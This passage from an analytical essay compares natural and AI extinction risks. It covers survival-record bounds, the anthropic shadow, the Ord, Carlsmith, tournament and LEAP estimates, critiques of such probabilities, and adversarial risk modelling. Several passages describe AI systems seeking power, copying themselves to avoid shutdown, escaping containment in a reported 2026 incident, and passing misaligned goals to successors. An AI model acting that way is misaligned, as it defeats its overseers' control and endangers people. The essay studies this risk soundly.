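- If *p* is 1 in 14,000, it is exp(−14.3), which is less than one in a million.

The annual risk is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and likely below 1 in 87,000. Over a century, these limits become about 1 in 140 and 1 in 870.

These limits are loose upper bounds. Ord's figure for natural risks, about 1 in 10,000 per century, is about one-eleventh of the tighter limit. That limit even allows for very deadly eruptions. At a rate of one every 17,000 years, humanity has lived through about twelve super-eruptions. If each had carried a one in six chance of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would still have been about 11%.

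Extending the record to the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the tighter limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or 1 in 8,700 per century, provided that earlier human species faced similar risks. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record, which implies a similar risk of roughly 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 10,000 per century.

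This reasoning is of little use for new dangers. Baum uses a related formula, which estimates the annual probability of a disaster as 1/(3*n*) after *n* years without one. It gives 1 in 600,000 for natural extinction and about 1 in 230 for nuclear weapons, which were 77 years old when he wrote. The nuclear figure is higher only because the record is shorter, so it isn't evidence that nuclear weapons are the greater threat.

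### Histories nobody could have observed

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom think that the record of past disasters makes the world look safer than it is. If one of those disasters had wiped out humans or their ancestors, nobody would be here to study it, so the only observable histories are those in which people survived. The three researchers call the unobservable histories the *anthropic shadow*.

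In their example, a Toba-sized eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such Earths, the volcano erupts on 500, and people survive on 50 of those. Together with the 500 Earths that had no eruption, that leaves 550 inhabited Earths, of which only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high as the survivors' records suggest, and the error is larger for deadlier events.

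The problem is smaller for asteroids, because astronomers can count them in the sky regardless of Earth's history. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom avoid the problem for events that would destroy whole planets by considering when Earth formed. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that these events strike our galaxy less than once in a billion years.

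Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their limits on the extinction rate against the objection. They assumed that a species needs time to become capable of studying its past, and modelled that delay in four ways. If extinction had been very likely each year, the few species to get that far would have done so unusually fast, and their scientists would find a short history behind them, whereas humans find a long one. In the simplest model, the correction always raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The limits fail only if the delay is almost fixed at close to 200,000 years, with practically no chance of ending sooner. The team considers this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

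In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that any correction is necessary. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's geology and whose existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes. She would take humanity's survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that a human with the same information should agree, even though only the Martian could have found Earth lifeless.

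The two sides disagree about whether to count our survival as evidence, as the eruption example shows. Suppose people find one eruption in eleven periods of a million years. If the true chance per period is 1 in 11, the probability that they survive and find exactly this record is 3.9%. If the true chance is 1 in 2, it is 0.05%, so the evidence favours the lower rate by about 70 to 1. If we instead take survival for granted and ask how likely survivors are to find this record, the probabilities become 10% and 39%, and the evidence favours the higher rate. Thomas replies that survival is something we have learned about the world, so we can't leave it out. He expects disagreement over one of his premises, that we can reason about these chances as we do about coin flips even when the outcome affects how many people exist.

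Forum writers have also disputed the anthropic shadow. *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that it appears only under a very specific choice of who counts as an observer. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* compares worlds where nuclear war has a 99% chance of causing extinction with worlds where the chance is 10%. People alive after the Cold War should favour the safer kind by 90 to 1.

Thomas has the stronger argument, since his opponents discard a fact that everyone accepts. In any case, the dispute hardly affects a list with a 10% threshold, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity leaves plenty of people to record it.

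### Old hazards and a new society

Baum objects that the people threatened by natural hazards have changed, even though the hazards have stayed much the same. Most people now depend on power grids, long supply chains and international trade, and their ancestors' survival is poor evidence that these would hold up. Applying the survival calculation at the same 10% level to the roughly 10,000 years that civilisation in any form has existed gives a ceiling of about 2.3% per century for a worldwide collapse from natural causes. For industrial society, which is roughly 200 years old, the ceiling is 68%, so the record rules out very little.

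Solar storms are his clearest example, though they aren't on the five-threat list. The storm of 1859 disrupted telegraph systems, but it would have harmed almost nobody in any earlier age. Estimates of how often a storm that strong occurs range from once in 100 years to once in 500. Today one could damage power networks and satellites and, according to some studies, cost trillions of dollars.

Baum finds similar weaknesses for the natural hazards on the list. A pandemic could keep so many people from work that food stops reaching shops. An eruption near Taiwan could cut off much of the world's supply of computer chips. Between 1990 and 2018, seven small asteroid impacts prompted some military reaction, and he fears that commanders might mistake a future one for a nuclear attack. Deaths from such a mistake would count under nuclear war on the five-threat list, so this danger doesn't raise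 the asteroid entry.

His argument can raise the other entries only up to a limit, because a hazard cannot cause catastrophes more often than it occurs. Even if every impact by an asteroid wider than one kilometre killed a tenth of humanity, the chance of such a catastrophe would be about 1 in 120,000 per century after allowing for surveys. The same assumption gives 0.6% for super-eruptions. The figure for eruptions could be higher only if smaller ones were as deadly. The chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more is 4 to 8% per century, depending on whether one uses the ice record or the deposits, but it would have to cause a famine that killed 800 million people. Baum gives reasons to think that failing trade could make an eruption much deadlier, but he offers no estimate and calls his conclusions tentative. The entry for pandemics could rise the most, since moderately severe ones are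 already common.

A breakdown in trade could starve a city, but it is less likely to cause extinction because it would do much less harm to people who grow their own food. When Baum describes how modern life could make extinction more likely, he has to imagine a future with no subsistence farmers left.

Baum makes an exception for disease. In the past, a lethal infection might have wiped out one isolated group and left no trace, but travel could now spread it everywhere. He concludes that humanity's long record of survival is compatible with a high risk of extinction from natural pandemics today. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that for natural disease to pose an extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 a year, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if one accepts the two-million-year record. Travel and crowded cities raise the risk, while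 medicine and public health lower it, and Baum doesn't estimate the net effect.

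## Estimating a conflict that has never happened

Humanity's long survival is evidence that eruptions and impacts rarely kill everyone, but it isn't evidence about machines that nobody has built yet. There are also no past conflicts with AI systems to count. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers fitting a trend to the deaths AI has caused so far, as one can for terrorism, but there are too few deaths to establish a good trend. If one did emerge, it would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to current systems.

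A war between machines and humanity has no base rate, so people have estimated its probability in three other ways. Some break the scenario into steps and multiply their probabilities, some compare AI with earlier species or technologies, and some ask forecasters.

### Breaking the scenario into steps

Ord's 1 in 10 is the product of two probabilities. He told Wiblin and colleagues that people had about a 50% chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity within the century. If they did, he saw an 80% chance that humanity would come through it still in charge of its future. Multiplying the remaining 20% by the 50% gives 10%.

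The first number matched surveys of AI experts and of the public, both of which gave about 50%. Ord had less evidence for the second. Researchers trying to align AI with human values were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful, so he thought it hard to defend a chance of success above 80%. He was estimating the chance of a loss of control rather than of extinction. He suggested that an AI that had gone badly wrong might not want to kill everyone, because humans could be the most interesting thing within its reach.

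Modest changes to either number make a large difference:

| Assumptions | Chance that it arrives | Chance of disaster if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord in 2020 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Both ten points higher | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Both ten points lower | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Ord's arrival estimate, but 95% confidence in a good outcome | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |

With Ord's figures, changing the chance of arrival by ten percentage points changes the product by two points, while the same change in the chance of disaster changes it by five. The result therefore depends most on the chance of disaster, which has the least evidence behind it.

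Ord did not see this as a serious problem. He said that 2% was not very different from his 10%, because a little evidence can move an estimate by a factor of five in such an uncertain field, and that people should do much the same in either case. He also described his figure as an average over a broad range, and such an average can be far higher than most of the values in it. If the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 29%, the average is about 10%. Evidence that ruled out the highest value would cut the average to about half a percent.

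Ord has since changed his view of the first number. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He uses the term for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science. His 80% interval ran from about three years to more than a hundred, which implies a chance of up to 90% that such AI arrives within a century. Multiplying that by the old 20% would give a risk of up to 18%.

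But the second number may have changed too. In his 2024 talk, Ord called the picture for AI mixed. Language models had been trained on a great deal of writing about human values, and they were not agents unless people made them so, but the largest companies had started a race that he feared would push laboratories into riskier releases. In 2026 he added that a misaligned model could pass its goals on to a successor it helped design.

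Carlsmith's estimate, which Hadshar summarises, has more steps. It runs to 2070 and concerns systems that combine advanced abilities with planning and strategic awareness. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

- Such systems become possible and affordable to build: 65%.
- People have strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
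- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.

The product is about 14%, compared with Carlsmith's 5% estimate for an existential catastrophe, which requires further steps. Hadshar lists the 14% beside forecasts of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but the 14% is for a trillion dollars of damage, which could occur without killing anyone.

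Raising all four probabilities by ten points would make the product 25%, and lowering them all by ten points would make it 6%. The number of steps also matters. Someone who gives every step a 60% chance gets 22% with three steps and 5% with six, even if both versions describe the same scenario. The steps in the longer version are smaller, so each should have a higher probability, and an estimator who forgets this will get too low a result. The result will also be too low if disaster could happen in a way the steps leave out.

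### Comparing AI with earlier species and technologies

Ord argues that humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, control the future of life on Earth because we are better at thinking, communicating and working together. He worries that a machine that surpassed us in these abilities would take away that advantage. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a more pessimistic version of this argument, which holds that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

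The comparison gives a reason for concern but no clear probability. Many smaller animals survived the arrival of humans, and humans design AI, whereas the animals that died out did not design humans. Ord adds that the comparison is weaker if AI only answers questions, because such a system is not remotely like a species.

Past technologies are just as hard to interpret. Governments built nuclear weapons despite the obvious danger, and some planners counted the prospect of mutual destruction as an advantage. Yet researchers mostly don't want to clone humans. In his 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord credited this more to a change in moral norms than to inspections. He said that intellectuals of 1880 to 1920 expected everyone to engineer later generations once they knew how.

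The estimate therefore depends largely on which comparison the forecaster chooses. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study observed that the world usually changes slowly and concluded that rapid extinction was unlikely. This observation and the one about the fate of the large mammals are both true, and neither side had a rule for deciding how much each should count.

### The 2022 tournament

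The most elaborate attempt to ask forecasters was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields related to the risks. Over four stages, they made forecasts, explained them in writing and revised them after team discussions. The organisers hoped each group would learn from the other.

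The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for the years after 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast. Those whose predictions of the others' forecasts were closest scored best. The organisers also offered prizes for good written explanations.

These were the median forecasts for 2100. They come from superforecasters except in the first row, which gives the view of about thirty AI experts:

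| Cause | Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 survive) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

The 0.05% estimate for non-anthropogenic causes (those that begin without human action) is close to the 0.06% per century calculated from the geological record if one super-eruption in ten kills a tenth of humanity. No similar check exists for the AI estimates. Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe nearly six times as high as superforecasters did, and the chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high.

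In percentage points, the groups differed less in the near term. The median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35% among AI experts and 0.01% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe by 2050, the medians were 5% and 0.73%.

The teams argued mainly about whether anyone would build AI that was advanced enough in time, and how it could kill so many people. Those who doubted extinction pointed out that millions live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others suggested engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, and noted that an AI might need to succeed only once. Some imagined machines that made the planet too cold for people.

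Participants who did best at reciprocal scoring tended to give lower estimates. Among AI experts, the top fifth, which was only five people, had a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction. Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had discussed forecasts with one another at length. Their scores may reflect familiarity with their colleagues as much as insight into AI.

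### Why the two sides did not converge

Few participants changed their minds after four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, which forecasters can do more comfortably when nobody will soon prove them wrong. As evidence, the team reports that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These people also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

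Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one doubted that written threads suited such complex questions, and another said the work took longer than expected and wore down their motivation. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The experts who took part may also have differed from experts in general. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat to humanity, compared with 9% of superforecasters. One commenter suspects that experts willing to spend months on an unusual tournament are more open to unusual conclusions.

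The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in ...") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought, as a personal judgement rather than a test result, that the answer format had affected tournament participants less, since most experts already had views and superforecasters were used to probabilities.

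In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk from AI. The eleven sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the eleven concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks they read, wrote and talked on video calls, with the typical sceptic spending 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts hardly changed. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

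Both groups expected the technology to arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work. If we treat each group's median risk estimate, like Ord's, as the chance of such AI multiplied by the chance of disaster given it, the second chance is about 0.13% for the sceptics and about 23% for the concerned group, close to Ord's 20%. Medians do not multiply exactly, but almost the whole gap between the groups must come from how likely they thought disaster would be once such AI existed.

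Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2045, and the sceptics around 2450. The organisers also asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause at least one of these at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. By this measure the sceptics also consider AI dangerous, but they expect most of the danger to come after 2100.

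The study's definition of existential catastrophe also helps explain the low figure. Besides extinction, it covered only collapses in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. A permanent loss of control in which people lived comfortably would not have counted.

The participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would sway them.

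Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) notes that an OpenAI model broke out of containment in July 2026 and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident is evidence that capable systems can get past their developers' safeguards, which is a reason to raise an estimate of the risk. However, the estimate cannot be calculated from this incident, because it does not show how often similar ones would grow into a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

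### How the early forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes of this and three other tests of AI, and experts 24.6%.

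Across all the questions, the experts and the other group were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, where the experts' median forecasts were further off. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, but the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

Forecasters' short-term accuracy also had no clear relationship with how worried they were about extinction, so the results gave no basis for choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

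The surprise about AI progress is relevant to when powerful AI will arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had transformed the economy to a similar degree. The superforecasters who answered raised their median chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. So even if superforecasters became certain that such AI was coming, they would still give a lower figure than experts gave without that assumption. To close the gap, the two groups would have to agree about what happens after it arrives, and the first 38 questions provide little evidence about that.

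### Forecasts from 2026

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so newer forecasts draw on more evidence. The best comparison comes from LEAP, a monthly survey that asks 339 experts about AI (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that meets the tournament's 10% threshold.

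The answer depended heavily on the speed of progress. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median forecasts:

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
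| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Panellists on both sides agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. The more optimistic panellists expected that smaller disasters would force governments to act before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

Comparing these figures with other threats requires a single number that does not assume either scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel's first results, gives an average chance of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, leaving 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is about 4% to 8%. This estimate is rough because it combines averages with medians and uses older answers about progress, and a commenter disputes the post's summary of those answers.

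The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, the median was 15% by 2100, and the typical expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

These shares are not estimates for a war between machines and humanity. Some panellists gave AI a large share because they expected it to play a part in almost every kind of disaster, so a war that people start with AI's help could count towards the 67%. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks.

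The same experts gave much higher odds for a smaller disaster. Their median estimate was a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which requires a machine to turn against people.

Another survey from 2026 can look far more alarming because it used different definitions. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that the 272 experts surveyed considered 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. With practical precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. LEAP's threshold requires 800 million deaths, so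 the experts could hold these views and still agree with LEAP's 1% for 2030.

People who work on AI safety give even higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers concerned with existential risk answered a survey before a private meeting. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and half were between 14% and 50%.

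Part of the difference from LEAP comes from the question, since permanent disempowerment need not involve mass death. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment a significant possibility. The choice of respondents also matters, because people who consider AI an extreme danger are more likely to make it their career and to be invited to such a meeting. The 25% fairly summarises what this group believes, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the average view of AI experts.

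Selection can bias a survey in either direction. Researchers who find the idea of machine takeover absurd may not answer a survey about it, but those who have stopped working on AI because of the danger may not answer either. A larger sample doesn't fix either problem. Measuring the bias would require knowing how the people who declined would have answered.

### Are such probabilities any use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore these probabilities. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

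A forecaster could estimate the probability of a war between machines and humanity from similar past events, as an insurer does when pricing car insurance. But some researchers argue that neither animal extinctions nor the industrial revolution can be used to predict whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster could also use a reliable theory. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from a record of small impacts, and they know enough physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how technology and governments will develop.

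That leaves personal judgement, which a good track record might support. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting human extinction. They also show that exaggerated estimates of small risks are hard to detect. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. When the true chance is one in a million, that forecaster overstates it by a factor of ten thousand. Telling the two apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

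This calculation applies only to small probabilities. If a forecaster gave each of twenty unrelated events a 20% chance and none happened, the error would be fairly clear, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 1% of the time. But nobody has twenty cases of superhuman AI to check, so the concerned group's 20% is just as hard to test as the sceptics' 0.12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates are too high. People often enter AI research because they believe it will change the world, and many forecasters belong to communities that worry about existential risk. Some scoring methods also impose an unlimited penalty on forecasters who give zero probability to an event that then happens, which discourages very low estimates. They think reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' estimates, does not solve the problem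 because participants in a future tournament could start from the medians of the last one.

Later results support one part of this argument, that short-term accuracy is a poor guide to whose long-term estimates to trust. But Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that anyone who gives the estimates some weight should prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts, and the two groups have since proved about equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to doubt that forecasts about AI are always too alarmist.

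Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that putting beliefs into numbers makes it possible to hold people to account and see who predicts AI progress well. She recommends using probabilities alongside scenarios and verbal forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with her about milestones such as test results or economic effects, where forecasters can build up a track record. Narayanan co-authored the paper that introduced LEAP. They object to extending such forecasts to extinction.

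Ord does not think an unproved danger should start with a tiny probability. If typical researchers think there is an even chance of building something more intelligent than humans, he sees no reason to start by assuming that humans will almost certainly stay in control. He considers any starting probability between 5% and 95% reasonable. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Wiblin's co-host Arden Koehler objected that by this logic we should worry most about dangers nobody has thought of. Ord agreed that concern requires some positive reason beyond uncertainty, and he finds one in the comparison with other species.

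That comparison justifies taking the danger seriously, but it doesn't justify a figure of 20% rather than 2%. Ord's range of 5% to 95% would give a product between 2.5% and 47.5%, even with the chance of arrival fixed at 50%.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay objects that if nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they know this. They recommend policies that would help even if the danger were negligible, and the reader asks for policies that would also help if it were high.

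Their argument is strongest against burdensome restrictions. They examine only the reasons for thinking estimates too high, on the grounds that a government must justify limiting people's freedom. That reason doesn't apply to ranking threats, where an estimate that is too low distorts the order as much as one that is too high.

The accuracy an estimate needs depends on its purpose. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that weighing the costs and benefits of a policy requires a fairly accurate probability, whereas setting priorities may require only knowing which threat is more likely. They also warn against dismissing a threat because estimates of it vary widely. One study put the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, and Rowe and Beard see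 the high upper end as a reason to pay more attention. They accept that a wrong or overconfident number can do more harm than having none, especially if it only reflects existing biases. But leaving AI off a list because no number is reliable still ranks it below every threat on the list.

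## When the threat responds to defences

Storing food does not change the chance that a supervolcano will erupt, but guarding a target may lead terrorists to attack a different one. Risk analysts use the term *adaptive adversary* for an opponent that observes defences and changes its actions in response. If AI systems ever acted against humanity, they might do the same, and any estimate that ignored their reactions could become wrong as soon as people acted on it. Most work on this problem comes from counterterrorism, because the US government wanted to compare terrorist attacks with floods and earthquakes.

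### The 2010 review of homeland security

The US Department of Homeland Security deals with both terrorism and natural disasters, and was trying to measure them on a common scale. Congress asked for an outside assessment, and a National Research Council committee produced the *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The committee examined six of the department's models and processes and judged the department's work on natural hazards near the state of the art.

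In flood analysis, engineers estimate from records how often a river will reach a given flow, calculate the chance that a levee fails at that flow, and use census and property data to estimate the damage. They can then compare their predictions with past floods. The results can still be uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more, as the National Research Council acknowledges, but analysts can usually say how large the uncertainty is.

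The department had few past terrorist attacks to learn from and no good theory of how terrorists behave. Outside natural disasters, the committee found no method adequate to support decisions, because nobody had tested whether the methods worked. Some results also looked more precise than they were. In one briefing, a high metal fence with barbed wire scored 71 and a six-foot wooden fence scored 13, but none of the officials could say whether the ratio meant anything. The committee concluded that the risks from terrorism and natural disasters "cannot be combined in one meaningful indicator of risk".

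It still described comparison as worthwhile, provided that the department set the results side by side in their own units. It described ranking protective measures as more promising than ranking threats, since one investment might reduce the harm from both storms and attacks.

Some natural disasters have no precedent, so missing data alone doesn't explain the committee's conclusion. In one of the committee's examples, an earthquake breaches the levees of a river delta in California, lets in salt water and cuts off much of Los Angeles's water supply for nine months. Estimating that risk, or how many people a super-eruption would kill, is about as hard as estimating the risk of a terrorist attack. An attacker poses a further problem, because defences change the threat.

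### Why the factors cannot simply be multiplied

The department often calculated risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. Multiplying them this way assumes the three are independent. That is often reasonable for a flood, because raising a levee doesn't change how much rain falls.

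An attacker looks for targets where vulnerability and consequence are high, so strengthening one target makes an attack on another more likely. The National Research Council therefore writes risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, R = f(T, V, C), and rejects simply multiplying the three to calculate terrorism risk.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticises the formula for ignoring correlations between its factors. A made-up example shows how much these correlations can matter. At both an airport and a dam, the chance of an attack is 8% in half of all months and 2% in the other half. The chance that an attack would succeed is 80% in half of all months and 20% in the rest. Both sites average 5% for threat and 50% for vulnerability, so the formula gives each a 2.5% monthly chance of a successful attack.

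Now suppose that police guard the airport whenever they expect an attack, while attackers wait until the guards have left the dam:

- Airport: (8% × 20% + 2% × 80%) ÷ 2 = 1.6%
- Dam: (8% × 80% + 2% × 20%) ÷ 2 = 3.4%

The dam is more than twice as dangerous as the airport. If its threat were a tenth lower in every month, the formula would rank it below the airport, though its true risk would still be nearly twice as high.

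Natural hazards also have this problem, to a lesser extent. A stronger levee can encourage people to build houses behind it, which increases the damage if it fails. But the river behaves as before, and planners can estimate how many houses people will build.

### A blind hazard and a deliberate attacker

Imagine a power network with three weak points. If struck, the control room fails 30% of the time, the substation 20% and the pipeline 10%. Storms hit each one equally often, so a storm has a (30 + 20 + 10) ÷ 3 = 20% chance of causing a failure. A saboteur who knows which point is weakest strikes the control room and succeeds 30% of the time.

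Engineers can spend their whole budget on making the control room completely safe. For the same money, they could reduce its chance of failure by 20 percentage points and the substation's by 10:

| Protection | Storm | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% |
| Control room made completely safe | 10% | 20% |
| Same budget divided between control room and substation | 10% | 10% |

Making the control room safe halves the danger from storms but cuts the saboteur's chance of success by only a third, because the saboteur attacks the substation instead. A planner who assumed the saboteur would keep attacking the control room would have predicted the danger from sabotage to fall to zero.

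Protection can also change the ranking. If a century brings 16 storms and 10 acts of sabotage, storms cause 3.2 failures without protection and sabotage causes 3. With a completely safe control room, storms cause 1.6 failures and sabotage causes 2, so sabotage ranks first even though neither threat has become more common.

In this example, dividing the budget makes no difference to storms but halves the saboteur's remaining chance. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, studied a more general version of the problem and found that a defender should concentrate resources where they have the greatest effect if the threat is random, but spread them to protect the most vulnerable sites if it is an opponent. Cox similarly recommends predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence that leaves the least damage after that response.

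Attackers can also change how hard they try. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, show in a mathematical model that an attacker facing stronger defences may put in more effort to make up for the lower chance of success, or may put in less because the attack is no longer worthwhile. If saboteurs in the example give up when their chance of success falls below 15%, dividing the budget ends sabotage. Analysts will underestimate the value of defence if they ignore the possibility that attackers give up, and overestimate it if they ignore switching between targets.

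### Can anyone put a probability on an attack?

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that even unbiased, well-trained experts may be unable to judge how likely different attacks are. Suppose they rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defenders are probably ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. The attacker therefore chooses the middle one, and the two that the experts thought most likely do not happen. A less confident attacker might instead copy whichever attack the experts considered most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then come true, even one produced at random.

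Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. Spending the whole defence budget on B, the more dangerous plan, reduces its death toll to 100,000, while dividing the budget reduces the death toll of either plan to 200,000. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Dividing the budget then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending B alone.

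Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the product formula as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that every probability depends on what the forecaster knows, whether it concerns a terrorist or a machine part. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of facts that only the attackers know.

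They also warned against being impressed by high accuracy scores. A model that predicts each country will stay as it was last year, whether at war or at peace, can score well and still miss every new war. The equivalent for a conflict with AI would be to forecast each year that none will happen because none has happened yet, which would be right until the year the first conflict began.

*Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 works on terrorism risk published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, defends the use of probabilities. It argues that attackers can exploit a ranking only if they know how the defenders made it, and that rejecting probabilities on these grounds leads to a refusal to estimate anything. Analysts who avoid numbers still hold beliefs about what is likely. The review recommends Bayesian methods, in which analysts state an initial probability and update it as evidence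 arrives. It also notes that game theory, the mathematical study of opponents' choices, often assumes that both sides are fully informed and rational.

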